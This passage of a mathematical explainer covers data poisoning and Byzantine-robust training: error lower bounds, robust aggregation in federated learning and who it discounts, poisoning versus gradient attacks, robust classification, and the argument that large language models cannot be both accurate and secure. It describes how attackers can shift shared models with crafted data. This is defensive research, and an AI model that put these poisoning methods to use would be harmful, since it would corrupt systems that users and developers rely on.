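which is of order ζ²f/N. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, use this construction to prove a limit on model training.

With ζ = 1 and 10 false users out of 1,000, a is about 10 and the error is at least 0.05. If all answers had to lie between −1 and +1, the lower bound would be 0.01. Reducing the number of false users from 10 to 1 cuts the lower bound to a tenth when the range is known, but only to about a third when just the variance is bounded.

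As in the survey of repair costs, the reason is that a bound on variance allows a smaller minority to be further from the rest, whereas a ball limits the distance regardless of the minority's size.

### Honest minorities and attackers

In the example with 1,000 users, the platform could avoid choosing between the two explanations by answering −0.99. Many robust rules instead return the majority's answer. The median, for example, is −1, which is correct if the ten dissenters are attackers and wrong by 0.02 if they are honest. This error grows with the size of the honest minority, even when nobody attacks. If 900 honest users answer −1 and 100 honest users answer +1, the average is −0.8, but the median is still −1.

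Some guarantees force this choice. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020), the source of the ball theorem, requires the error to be at most a constant times the largest distance between two honest vectors. If the honest users all agree, that distance is zero and the estimate must be exact. A platform that offers this guarantee has to answer −1 in the example, since the 990 who agree could be all the honest users. It must therefore ignore any minority no larger than the number of possible attackers.

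The 2020 paper's setting makes the problem worse, because there is no central server and messages may take arbitrarily long. A participant cannot wait to hear from all N participants, since the f corrupt ones may never reply, so it may miss up to f honest ones. If those f share the minority's view, the honest minority is twice as large as it appears. The paper proves that no algorithm in this setting can guarantee an error below 2f/(N − f) times the largest distance between honest answers. For 10 corrupt participants among 1,000 and honest answers of −1 and +1, this bound is about 0.04.

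Researchers have looked for this effect in federated learning, where users train a model on their own data and send a server only their proposed changes to the model, called updates. The server combines the updates, often using a robust rule instead of averaging them. According to the survey *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023), rules that exclude updates far from the overall direction basically assume that all users' data follow the same distribution.

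Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured which participants such rules discount. The study compared the ordinary average with seven robust rules on three medical datasets, each divided among four to six real hospitals or regions. When every hospital had equal weight, the median-type rules, the trimmed mean and a rule that shortens large updates discounted whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates, which was not always the smallest. In the heart disease data it was the smallest, a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients, 6 percent of the total. In the breast cancer and skin lesion data, larger institutions lost influence instead. For the median-type rules and the shortening rule, the correlation between an institution's size and its influence in those two datasets ranged from −0.35 to −0.77.

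This is a single preprint with very few participants per dataset, but its results are consistent with earlier work that Malkani cites. Karimireddy and colleagues found that coordinate-wise medians favour groups of similar users, and Touat and Bouchenak observed unfairness between demographic groups under robust rules.

When a hospital attacks, the loss of its honest data can reduce accuracy more than the attack itself. Malkani compared runs in which a hospital attacked with runs in which it was absent. In the skin lesion data, the absence of the largest hospital lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points. Its attack lowered accuracy by a further 2.3 to 3.8 points under rules that count hospitals equally.

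Weighting hospitals by their number of records keeps more of a large hospital's information, but it means an adversary needs to control most of the records rather than most of the hospitals. The largest hospital held 53.4 percent of the skin images, so it alone determined the weighted median. If it was corrupt, more than half the weight was contaminated, even though only one hospital in six was attacking. Under the rules that used these weights, its attack lowered performance by 16.1 to 25.1 points more than losing its data would have.

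Some training methods try to protect minorities by enlarging the updates of users for whom the model performs badly. *FUSE* (2026) points out that a server can then no longer tell these users from attackers by the size of their updates. Its proposed screening method also uses a small trusted dataset, but still rejected up to 9.7 percent of the honest updates that the enlargement was meant to protect.

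Attackers can avoid being flagged by any outlier detector if they make their updates look normal. *Fairis* (2026) describes attacks that make a model less fair while barely changing its overall accuracy and keeping the attackers' updates within the normal range of honest ones.

### Many records from users who agree

When honest users agree, grouping records by user makes the adversary weaker. If each user reports one toss of either the fair coin or the bent coin, which lands heads with probability 0.51, an additive adversary with 1 percent of the users can make one coin look like the other. If each user reports 100 tosses, the number of heads averages 50 for the fair coin and 51 for the bent one, with a standard deviation of 5. The distance between these batches is about 0.08, so the adversary would need more than 7 percent of the users. With m tosses per user, the distance grows roughly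 in proportion to √m until it approaches its maximum of 1. The difference between coins that a fixed share of false users can hide therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

Qiao and Valiant introduced this problem in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017). Their example is a phone keyboard that learns which word people mean by a particular typing error. No one person supplies enough data to determine the word, people make different errors, and some may try to sabotage the result. Formally, at least a 1 − ε fraction of users are honest, and each honest user supplies m independent records from their own distribution, which is within total variation distance h of the target. Dishonest users may choose their batches after seeing the honest ones.

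Qiao and Valiant proved that the best possible error is of order

h + ε/√m,

even with infinitely many users. For the lower bound, let s = ε/√(2m). Honest users toss a coin that lands heads with probability (1 − s)/2 in one case and (1 + s)/2 in the other. Batches of m tosses from the two coins are at most ε apart, so the adversary can make the data identical. The true target may be h below the honest users' coin in the lower case and h above it in the higher case. The two targets are then 2h + s apart, and any estimate misses one of them by at least h + s/2.

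The term h remains even when there are no false users, because this model allows every honest user to deviate from the target in the same direction. In the ball theorem, the target is the average of the honest users, so their disagreements cause no error unless there are false users. Suppose honest answers lie within 0.5 of some central value and 1 percent of users are false. The error can be 0.5 or more if the platform wants the central value, but the limit is about 0.005 if it wants the honest average.

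Qiao and Valiant's main algorithm reaches the best rate when ε is below 1/900. For every subset of the possible values, it counts how many of each user's records fall in the subset and uses these counts to estimate the subset's probability. It then looks for a distribution that fits all the estimates. With n possible values there are 2ⁿ subsets, so the method is slow unless n is small. Chen and colleagues later gave an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for any fixed integer t ≥ 4. Its error bound has ε^(1−1/t)·√(t/m) in place of ε/√m. This approaches the best rate as t grows, but the running time rises steeply with t.

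### Batches in many dimensions

Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation with Untrusted Batches*, extend this work to averages of d-dimensional data. They assume the following:

- A share ε of the N users is corrupt, and the adversary sees all the data before acting.
- Each honest user supplies m independent records, with variance at most 1 in every direction.
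- The mean of each honest user's distribution lies within √α of the target.
- Both ε and α are below 0.1.

The best possible error is then of order

√(ε/m) + √(d/(mN)) + √α,

and a polynomial-time algorithm attains it, up to a logarithmic factor in the amount of data. The terms represent false users, ordinary sampling error and heterogeneity. More records per user reduce the first two but not √α.

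If α = 0, the platform can average each user's records, which lowers the variance to 1/m, and apply a standard robust estimator to the N averages. The averages have standard deviation 1/√m, so the bounded-variance limit σ√ε becomes √(ε/m). With 1 percent false users and 100 records per user, this limit is 0.01, compared with 0.1 for one record per user.

For the same figures, Qiao and Valiant's term ε/√m is only 0.001. The rate is worse here because a bound on variance still allows rare, very large values. Suppose each record equals 100 with probability 1 in 10,000 and is otherwise 0. The variance is about 1 and the mean is 0.01. Among users with 100 records each, just under 1 percent have any record that isn't 0. Ignoring chance variation in how many such users there are, an adversary who controls 1 percent of the users can set all of these users' records to 0. The platform then receives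 only zeros, as it would if the mean were 0, so no estimator can guarantee an error below 0.005.

Honest users may also have some false records, perhaps because of faulty sensors. Aliakbarpour and colleagues study a second model, in which all honest users have the same distribution but the adversary also replaces a fraction α of each honest user's records. Pooling all the records regardless of user gives an error of order √(ε + α). Grouping them by user reduces this to order √α, provided that ε + 5α is below 1/18. If 4 percent of users are false and 0.1 percent of honest users' records are too, the error falls from about 0.20 to 0.03, ignoring constants. The false users add no more to the error than the false records do, because each user has m records and corrupting even one of them requires α to be at least 1/m.

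Farhadkhani and colleagues compare the two kinds of corruption when honest users also disagree. If f of N users are wholly false and b of the m records of every other user are false, their result for averages gives a squared error of order

ζ²f/N + σ²b/m.

They conclude that users whose data are entirely false are the greater threat in practice, because data often differ greatly from user to user. For equal shares of corruption, this is true only if ζ is larger than σ. In the ratings example, ζ = 0.5 and σ = 2, so spreading false records across all accounts would cause about four times as much error as concentrating them in a few.

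## From averages to trained models

Training a model means choosing its parameters, a list θ of d numbers, to fit the data. A loss function measures how badly θ fits each user's data, and the goal is to find the θ with the lowest average loss over honest users. The excess loss of any other θ is its average loss minus that minimum. Lower bounds on robust mean estimation apply to training because, for one simple loss, training and averaging are the same task. Upper bounds apply too, because most training methods compute an average at every step.

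### A loss whose best parameter is the mean

If user n supplies a vector xₙ and the loss is ‖θ − xₙ‖², the average loss over honest users equals

‖θ − x̄‖² + the average of ‖xₙ − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the honest mean. The second term does not depend on θ. The best parameter is therefore x̄, and the excess loss of any θ is exactly its squared distance from x̄. In the earlier example with 990 answers of −1 and 10 of +1, no estimate can be sure to lie closer than about 0.01 to the honest average, so no training method can guarantee an excess loss below about 0.0001.

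El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that an algorithm that robustly solves every learning problem must also estimate means robustly, since mean estimation is one of those problems. No training method can therefore have a guarantee that holds for every learning problem and beats the limits on mean estimation.

This argument doesn't give a bound for a particular model and dataset, which may be much easier than the worst case. Suppose a model only has to label a product "good" if its average honest rating is above 5. If the true average is 6, the standard deviation is 1 and 1 percent of the ratings are false, the median of a large sample is off by at most about 0.025, so the label is always right. Some errors in the parameters are also harmless. If a model's predictions depend only on the sum of two parameters, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change them. To show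 that poisoning must harm a particular model's behaviour, one has to find two honest datasets that the adversary can make look alike and that require noticeably different behaviour from that model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues claim only that training a large model securely is very unlikely to be easier than estimating a mean securely.

### Training as repeated averaging

The gradient of the loss at θ is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent starts from some θ and repeatedly takes a small step the opposite way:

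new θ = θ − γ · (average of the users' gradients),

where γ sets the length of the step. In the simplest kind of federated learning, the updates that users send to the server are these gradients. In ordinary training, one company holds all the data and computes the gradients itself, but it averages them in the same way.

If the server takes a plain average, a single user can set it to any value by choosing which vector to send, just as one rating of 94,100 could set the mean rating to 100. A robust average limits the damage at each step, and two inequalities show how this limits the damage to the final model.

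Write Q(θ) for the average honest loss, Q* for its minimum and ∇Q(θ) for its gradient. Suppose the robust average is never further than e from the true gradient. Suppose also that the loss is smooth, which means that moving θ by some distance changes the gradient by at most L times that distance. With steps of length γ = 1/L, each step then lowers the loss by at least

(‖∇Q(θ)‖² − e²) / (2L).

Training therefore makes progress as long as the true gradient is longer than e.

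A short gradient is a good sign only if the loss is never nearly flat far above its minimum. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, named after two mathematicians, rules this out by requiring that

‖∇Q(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ(Q(θ) − Q*)

for some constant μ > 0. A loss that meets the condition has no high plateaus and no valleys whose floor lies above the minimum. Bowl-shaped losses such as (μ/2)‖θ − x‖² satisfy it, and so do some losses with more complicated shapes. Combining the two inequalities gives

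new excess loss ≤ (1 − μ/L) · old excess loss + e²/(2L).

Each step shrinks the existing excess loss by a fixed proportion and adds a fixed amount, so the errors don't keep accumulating over thousands of steps. The excess loss settles at or below e²/(2μ). For example, if μ = 1 and the robust average is off by at most 0.05, the final excess loss is at most 0.00125.

Without the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, the first inequality still holds, so training reaches a point where the gradient is not much longer than e. But the loss there may be far above the minimum.

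### Matching bounds for training

In their 2024 paper, Farhadkhani and colleagues find the best achievable excess loss, up to constants, for smooth losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Two quantities describe how honest gradients vary:

- Heterogeneity: at every θ, the average squared distance between honest users' gradients and their mean is at most ζ².
- Sampling noise: the gradient of a single record differs from its user's own average gradient by a squared distance of at most σ² on average.

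σ² and ζ² are both variances summed over all the parameters. The number of parameters d doesn't appear explicitly in the bounds below, but it can affect them through σ² and ζ². For example, if the noise in each of the d coordinates has variance 1, then σ² = d.

If f of the N users submit poisoned data, with f less than N/2, no algorithm can guarantee an excess loss below the order of

(f/N) · ζ²/μ.

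The proof turns the earlier two-point argument for honest users with bounded variance into a training problem. Let the loss be (μ/2)(θ − x)². The gradient for a user with answer x is then μ(θ − x), so gradients that differ by ζ come from answers that differ by ζ/μ. That argument showed that an estimate of the honest mean may be off by half of (ζ/μ)√(f/(N − f)). Putting this error into the loss gives an excess of

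ζ²f / (8μ(N − f)).

The false users in this proof submit false answers but compute all their gradients correctly, so the limit holds even when attackers can only poison the data.

The upper bound holds against a much stronger adversary. A Byzantine user may send the server any message, including gradients that no dataset would produce. Farhadkhani and colleagues defend against this by combining momentum with a trimmed mean. Each honest user sends a running average of their recent gradients (the momentum), which reduces sampling noise. For each parameter, the server then discards the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest. If f/N stays below a fixed constant less than one half, the excess loss falls to the order of (f/N)ζ²/μ, the same order as the lower bound.

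According to the paper, defending against Byzantine users is not overkill even when real attackers can only submit data, at least for these losses, because preventing attackers from sending arbitrary messages would improve the best worst-case guarantee by at most a constant factor.

That factor could be large. With 10 false users among 1,000, the lower bound derived above is about 0.0013ζ²/μ. The paper's theorem for its algorithm gives an upper bound of about 0.28ζ²/μ, more than two hundred times as large. Both bounds scale the same way with f, N, ζ and μ, but the actual excess loss could lie anywhere between them.

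Trimming each parameter separately adds no extra error here, although coordinate-wise methods did badly in the earlier discussion of high dimensions. The squared errors across coordinates add up to about f/N times the total variance, and ζ² is already a total variance. The worst case for this bound occurs when honest users' gradients differ only along a single direction. If they differ about equally in every direction, and there are many more users than parameters, an estimator that uses directional variance can do much better.

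False users also slow training down. If each user processes one record per step, then after T steps each user has supplied a batch of T records, and the harm that false users can do under cover of sampling noise shrinks as T grows. To bring the excess loss within τ of its unavoidable level, the number of steps must be at least of order

((1 + f)/N) · σ²/(μτ),

plus a term that grows only with the logarithm of 1/τ. With no false users, having 1,000 users instead of one divides the main term by 1,000. With 10 false users among them, it divides the term by only about 91. The paper's algorithm needs a further factor of L/μ in this term, so its speed matches the lower bound only when L/μ is bounded. Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture that the extra factor is unavoidable for this class of losses.

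### False users and false records in training

When b of the m records of every honest user are false as well, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that the limit for averages carries over to training, divided by μ. The best possible excess loss is of order

(f/N) · ζ²/μ + (b/m) · σ²/μ.

To achieve it, each user sends the server a trimmed mean of the gradients from their own records, and the server takes a trimmed mean of the users' results.

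Entirely false users do more harm when honest users differ, because the differences make false users harder to detect. The server compares each user's gradient with those of other users, which honestly vary by about ζ. Trimming on a user's own device compares each record only with that person's other records, so a false record is hard to detect only if it falls within that person's own scatter, σ. Ignoring constants, with ζ = 2, σ = 1 and μ = 1, corrupting 1 percent of users adds about 0.04 in excess loss, while corrupting 1 percent of every user's records adds about 0.01. The order reverses if σ is larger than ζ, as it was in the ratings example.

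Adding users doesn't reduce either term if the fractions f/N and b/m stay the same. In the proof for the second term, every user has a copy of the same dataset, with the same b suspicious records, so additional users provide no new information.

These theorems concern the average loss, so they don't cover an attacker who wants the model to fail on a few chosen inputs. Farhadkhani and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold for some losses that violate the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, but they have not proved it.

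### Can poisoned data imitate false gradients?

Much research on robust training assumes that attackers send arbitrary gradients. Critics have called this unrealistic because someone who posts fake reviews never sends a gradient, and a company that trains on its own machines computes every gradient correctly. The 2024 lower bound partly answers this objection because its false users only submit data. But it covers only one worst case and doesn't establish whether a poisoner can reproduce a particular gradient attack.

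Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove that a poisoner can do so in one setting, personalised learning. Each user n has a personal model θₙ, and all users share a common model ρ. A phone keyboard could work this way, learning one person's vocabulary while borrowing from everybody else's. Training minimises

the sum over users of [ loss of θₙ on user n's data + λ‖ρ − θₙ‖² ].

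The second term pulls each personal model and the common model towards each other, and λ sets the strength of the pull.

The theorem concerns an attacker who wants to move the common model to a chosen target. It assumes that every user's loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, that the step size is constant, and that any user who supplies enough honest data ends up with the personal model they prefer, whatever the others submit. The paper proves that personalised versions of linear regression and of standard linear classification satisfy the last assumption. Under these assumptions, an attacker can reach the target by sending gradients that settle to a fixed value if and only if some dataset brings the common model as close to the target as the attacker likes.

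The proof replaces the gradient attack in two stages.

1. Once the attacker's gradients settle down, they exert a constant pull on the common model. A fixed false personal model would exert the same pull, because a user's pull depends only on the gap between their personal model and ρ.
2. To make the system learn that false personal model, the attacker submits many records, labelled as they would be by someone who really preferred it.

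Suppose 999 honest users have enough data to keep their personal models close to 0. With the squared penalty above, the common model is the average of the personal models. An attacker who wants to move the common model to 1 needs a personal model of 1,000, and can get it by submitting enough data consistent with 1,000. The platform can't prove that the data are false, because an honest user with very unusual preferences would send the same data.

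The same paper tests a simple protection that penalises the distance ‖ρ − θₙ‖ instead of its square. This limits each user's pull on the common model, however extreme their personal model is, and makes the common model the geometric median of the personal ones. In the experiments, a smoothed version of this penalty stopped attackers from manipulating the common model arbitrarily. The equivalence also holds for this penalty, so it equally restrains people who send gradients and people who send data.

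Even in convex problems, the equivalence doesn't cover gradient attacks that keep changing. The attacker may also need a very large dataset, whose size depends on what everyone else submits.

No such theorem exists for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. A gradient has one number for each parameter of the network, while a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has only 3,072 numbers, so many gradients cannot be produced by any image. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) compared poisoned data with arbitrary gradients as attacks on image classifiers. Poisoned data were less effective overall, but in some settings they still reduced the network to guessing at random. The attacker knew the network's current parameters and could submit new data at every step, unlike someone who posts fake reviews before training starts. Bouaziz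 and colleagues report that earlier attacks that inserted poisoned data only once lowered the performance of neural networks only slightly. Bounds proved for arbitrary gradients may therefore overstate what an ordinary poisoner can do to a neural network.

### Classification

Many models assign labels, such as "spam" or "not spam", and their error is the probability that they mislabel a new, unpoisoned example. Theorists have studied poisoned data in this setting since the 1980s, separately from the work on averages, but the limits come from the same kind of two-point argument.

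They mostly use two adversaries, malicious noise and nasty noise. Under malicious noise, each training record is selected at random with probability ε, and the adversary may write only the selected records. This is close to an additive adversary. Nasty noise is another name for the adaptive replacement adversary.

A deterministic classifier always gives the same label to the same input. Kearns and Li showed in 1993 that the best error such a classifier can guarantee under malicious noise is about ε/(1 − ε), as Blanc recounts in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026). Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz found in 2002 that the best guaranteed error under nasty noise is 2ε. These are the total variation distances that an additive adversary and a replacement adversary, respectively, can hide.

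The simple method of choosing the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data attains 2ε. The correct classifier disagrees with at most a share ε of the corrupted data, so the chosen one does too. In the worst case, all of its mistakes fall on honest records, and it also mislabels all the honest records that the adversary removed, which are another share ε, for a total of 2ε.

### How a coin toss halves the error

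Suppose copies of one message make up 2 percent of the training records before any tampering. Honest users all give it the same label, but the platform doesn't know whether that label is "spam" or "not spam". An adversary who controls 1 percent of the records reverses the labels on half of the copies. The platform then sees half the copies labelled "spam" and half labelled "not spam", whichever label is correct.

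A deterministic filter must choose one label for the message. If it chooses wrongly, it mislabels 2 percent of all email, or 2ε. A filter that tosses a coin each time the message arrives mislabels half of the copies whichever label is correct, so its error is 1 percent of all email, or ε.

The coin toss serves the same purpose as answering 6.14 when the average rating could have been 6 or 6.28. No label lies halfway between "spam" and "not spam", so a probability of one half takes the place of the midpoint. Blanc argues that such probabilities are also more informative, as they are in weather forecasts.

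The example depends on one message being very common. If no single input has a noticeable share of the probability, the platform can toss a coin for each possible input in advance and fix the results. The filter is then deterministic, and its error barely changes because the lucky and unlucky tosses average out. Blanc shows that common inputs are the only reason deterministic classifiers do worse.

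Randomising a classifier does not always bring its error down to ε. The table gives the best possible errors, with figures for ε = 10 percent. Blanc proved that randomised classifiers can attain the errors in the third column.

| Adversary | Best deterministic error | Best randomised error | At ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | ε/(1 − ε) | half of ε/(1 − ε) | 11.1% and 5.6% |
| Nasty noise, distribution of inputs unknown | 2ε | 1.5ε | 20% and 15% |
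| Nasty noise, distribution of inputs known | 2ε | ε | 20% and 10% |
| Nasty noise that changes labels only | 2ε | ε | 20% and 10% |

For malicious noise, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 1999 that no classifier can get its error below half of ε/(1 − ε). They could reach that limit only with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs, and with a realistic sample they reached six sevenths of ε/(1 − ε). Blanc's method comes within τ of the limit with on the order of V/τ² records. V is the VC dimension, which measures the flexibility of a family of classifiers as the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way.

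### The clean reference sample

The difference between 1.5ε and ε under nasty noise comes from the records that the adversary deletes. The surviving honest records resemble those under malicious noise, and a good randomised classifier mislabels at most about ε/2 of them, measured as a share of the original sample. A learner that doesn't know which inputs to expect can't tell what is missing, so its classifier may also be wrong on the whole deleted share ε, which brings the total error to 1.5ε. Blanc proved that no such learner can guarantee a lower error, even with unlimited data.

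To reach ε, the learner needs a reference sample, which is a set of genuine, unlabelled inputs that the adversary has not touched. In the email example, this would be a collection of ordinary messages that attackers could not add to or delete from. Blanc's method needs a reference sample of order V/τ⁴, up to logarithmic factors, which is more than the number of labelled records. When the adversary can change only labels, the training inputs are all genuine and serve as the reference sample.

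The method uses the reference sample to estimate, for every candidate classifier c, how much corruption the adversary would have needed if c were correct. Take any set A of inputs and calculate

(share of training records that contradict c or lie in A) − (share of reference inputs that lie in A).

If c is correct and nobody has corrupted the data, the two shares are equal apart from sampling error. Each corrupted record can raise the first share by at most one record's worth. The difference therefore estimates the least corruption that c would require, and the method takes the largest such estimate over a suitable collection of sets. It then looks for a randomised classifier whose rate of disagreement with each candidate c is no more than the estimate for c. The estimate for the correct candidate is at most about ε, so the classifier's error is too. In the email example, both candidates require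 1 percent corruption, and the coin-tossing filter disagrees with each of them on 1 percent of email.

Blanc proved that such a classifier always exists but had no fast way to find it. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, September 2026) gives a fast algorithm for finding one. The algorithm works in rounds and keeps a weighted collection of candidate classifiers. In each round it records the collection's weighted majority vote, then shifts weight towards candidates that disagree with that vote more than the estimated corruption allows. The final classifier picks one of the recorded votes at random for each input. The algorithm also relies on a clean reference sample.

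Each round calls a subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest mistakes on a given dataset. This is NP-hard in the worst case, even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. Klivans and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm that doesn't need the subroutine. It works for families of classifiers that low-degree polynomials approximate well, provided that uncorrupted inputs follow a well-behaved distribution. The simplest example is linear classifiers with Gaussian inputs. Earlier efficient algorithms had guaranteed no better than 2ε even for these.

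All of these results require that a single classifier in the family agree with every honest label, so they don't apply to questions on which honest users disagree, such as who is the greatest tennis player. When this assumption holds, the limits don't depend on the number of features or the spread of the data, because each false record counts for at most one mistake.

The algorithms are also "efficient" only in a loose sense. For linear classifiers with d features, the second algorithm comes within τ of the optimum in time d raised to a power of about 1/τ², ignoring constants and logarithms. This is polynomial in d for any fixed τ, but if 1 percent of the data is false, τ has to be below 0.01 for the guarantee to beat 2ε, and the power is then about 10,000.

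## The argument that large models cannot be both accurate and secure

El-Mhamdi and colleagues apply the limits on mean estimation to the largest models in use, such as those behind chatbots and recommendation systems. Their 2022 paper, revised in 2023, argues that these limits make a compelling case against the possibility of models that are both highly accurate and provably secure. It calls for a moratorium on deploying such models at scale. The argument has six steps:

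1. High accuracy requires a very large dataset, and most of the data come from users.
2. Some users are malicious, and the developer does not know which ones.
3. Honest users differ greatly from one another.
4. The models have up to trillions of parameters, so the vectors that users contribute can be extremely long.
5. Secure training is very unlikely to be easier than secure mean estimation.
6. If f of the N users are malicious and all vectors lie in a ball of radius Δ, no estimator can guarantee an error below Δf/(N − f).

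The last step sets a minimum error for every method, accurate or not. The conflict with accuracy arises when a developer tries to lower that minimum. Capping the length of every user's vector or training a model with fewer parameters makes Δ smaller, but the model then learns less about how honest users differ. In the extreme case, poisoning cannot affect a model that ignores its data, but that model is useless because it learns nothing from users.

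Half of the paper concerns privacy and rests on a separate theorem, which involves no malicious users. The theorem applies to differentially private methods, whose output barely changes when one user's data are removed. Their squared error must be at least of order dΔ²/N², or d²/N² if Δ is about √d, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the strength of the privacy guarantee. El-Mhamdi and colleagues infer that accuracy requires far more users than parameters. For a trillion parameters and a billion users, d²/N² is a million, but the theorem also divides by the fourth power of log(2d), which reduces the figure to less than 2 using natural logarithms. Adding users lowers this privacy bound, but does not lower the poisoning bound if the malicious share stays the same.

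### The data and the users

The paper's evidence that large models depend on user data dates from 2022 and earlier. Developers now also use licensed text, text they pay people to write, and synthetic text from other models. Outsiders often cannot tell how much of each goes into a model. *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* (2025) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed its exact data sources, although many people believe much of the data is public text from the internet.

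The bounds show how much the training mixture matters. If 1 percent of a developer's web text is malicious, and the developer gives half of the training weight to licensed books that attackers cannot alter, the malicious share falls to 0.5 percent. This roughly halves the lower bound on error for vectors in a known ball, but reduces it by only about 30 percent for data with bounded variance. Synthetic text helps only if the model that wrote it was clean, since a model trained on poisoned text may repeat what it learned.

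Books cannot replace every kind of user data. A phone keyboard has to learn which words people meant when they mistyped, and a recommendation system has to learn what they like. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' first premise is therefore more convincing for these systems than for a model that answers questions about chemistry.

The share of malicious users is harder to establish. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe one in a thousand as extremely optimistic, given the number of fake accounts on social media, and cite a 2019 CNN Business report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion of them that year. That figure counts removals, so it does not show what share of the remaining accounts are fake or how much training text fake accounts write. Many fake accounts also exist to sell products or inflate follower counts. Their posts may lower the quality of a model, but the lower bound describes attackers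 who coordinate to do as much damage as possible.

Counting accounts can also understate the threat, because one operator can publish far more than an ordinary user. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that disinformation campaigns produce vastly more data than the people who provide reliable information. Web pages often have no identifiable author, so a developer cannot give each person equal weight. ε is then the malicious share of the records, as it was when ten accounts posted 100 ratings each. Estimating it would require knowing how much malicious text gets past a developer's filters.

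El-Mhamdi and colleagues regard the differences between honest users as the main obstacle. They accept that training can withstand poisoning if most users are honest and each supplies enough data from the same distribution. They rightly consider that assumption unrealistic for large models, but users can supply very different data without disagreeing about anything. A chemist and a football fan write about different subjects, so their gradients point in different directions even if each would accept everything the other wrote. If an estimator can't determine whether the chemists are honest, its error as defined in the theorem may be large. But learning from what the chemists wrote doesn't make a model worse if it is true.

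### A squared error of one million

El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider a model with 10¹² parameters and one malicious user in a thousand. They calculate that no method can guarantee a squared distance below 10⁶ between the estimated mean and the honest mean.

The calculation assumes that Δ is about √d, the length of a vector of d numbers that are each about 1 in size. For d = 10¹², Δ is about 10⁶. Since f/(N − f) is about 0.001, the error is at least about 1,000, and the squared error is at least about a million. This arithmetic is correct for the sharper form of the theorem, but the published form has an extra factor of ½, which lowers the bound on the squared error to about half a million.

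An error of 1,000 in a ball of radius 1,000,000 is 0.1 percent of the radius, the same as the share of malicious users. The number of parameters does not affect this percentage. In a one-question survey with answers between −1 and +1, one malicious user in a thousand also causes an unavoidable error of about 0.1 percent of the radius.

In the tennis example, suppose 60 percent of honest users complete the sentence about the greatest player with "Roger Federer" and 40 percent with "Rafael Nadal". If one user in a thousand is malicious and always writes "Rafael Nadal", a model that reproduces the observed shares gives Federer a probability of 59.94 percent instead of 60. The theorem implies that no method can guarantee an error below about 0.05 percentage points on a question with two possible answers.

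The distance between two models' parameters does not by itself measure how differently the models behave. An error of 1,000 spread evenly over 10¹² parameters changes each one by 0.001. Rounding every parameter to the nearest 0.01 would move the model almost three times as far. Developers often round parameters to save memory, usually with little loss of quality. Swapping two units in the same layer of a neural network, together with their connections, can change many parameters by a large amount without changing any output.

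A shift of the same length can also be disastrous if it all falls on one parameter that is normally about 1, because that parameter then changes by a thousand times its usual size. Whether an error is harmful depends on its direction and on how sensitive the model's behaviour is to changes in that direction.

Loss is a better measure than distance, at least in the simple case where the best parameter is the mean. The unavoidable excess loss in that case is 10⁶. The proof compares two cases, in which the users who differ from the majority are either honest or malicious. If they are honest, even the best model has an average loss of about 4 × 10⁹, because no single model can fit every user. The excess is 0.025 percent of that loss. If they are malicious, the honest users agree exactly and the best model has zero loss, so the excess can't be expressed as a percentage of it. For comparison, returning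 the centre of the ball without using the data would give a loss of 10¹².

But comparing the error with the radius can also make the error look too small. The vectors in training are gradients, and honest gradients increasingly cancel as the model approaches its best parameters, so their average can be much shorter than any one of them. Gradient descent is guaranteed to make progress only while the true average gradient is longer than the error. If individual gradients have length 10⁶ and their average has length 100, an error of 1,000 is only 0.1 percent of the radius but ten times the length of the average that the server must estimate.

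### Disagreement along one line

In the proof of the theorem, every user's vector lies at one of two opposite points of the ball. The vectors differ only along the line between those points, so the problem is effectively one-dimensional. The other dimensions matter only because they make a radius of 10⁶ plausible.

The result is very different if honest users disagree equally in all directions. Suppose there are a billion users, of whom a million are malicious, and the honest vectors have length 10⁶ and point in random directions. Their total variance is about 10¹², much more than in the proof, where it is at most about 4 × 10⁹. But a billion vectors can vary in up to a billion perpendicular directions, and these share the total variance almost equally, so the variance along each is only about 1,000.

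*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) analyses an estimator that compares every group of N − f users, picks the group whose largest directional variance is smallest, and returns that group's average. Its squared error is at most a constant times the largest directional variance of the honest users.

A short calculation gives a value for the constant. The chosen group and the honest group each have N − f members, and they have all but at most f of them in common. Removing f members from a group of N − f moves its average by at most √(f/(N − 2f)) standard deviations in the direction of the shift. The chosen group's largest directional variance is no greater than that of the honest group, which is L. Moving from one group's average to the average of their common members, and from there to the other group's average, gives a total distance of at most

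2√(f/(N − 2f)) · √L.

With one malicious user in a thousand and L of about 1,000, the error is at most about 2. With the same ball and number of malicious users, the theorem's one-line example forces an error of about 1,000.

The theorem is still correct, because a ball contains both arrangements and a guarantee for every population in the ball must cover the worse one. Developers can partly check which arrangement they face. If all users' vectors vary little in every direction, so do the vectors of any group that contains nearly all the users, including the honest group, and the error is certain to be small. But if a few distant users make the variance large in some direction, developers cannot tell from the data whether those users are honest.

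Real users probably fall between these extremes. People who speak the same language or hold the same political views are likely to differ from everyone else in similar ways, which concentrates variance in certain directions.

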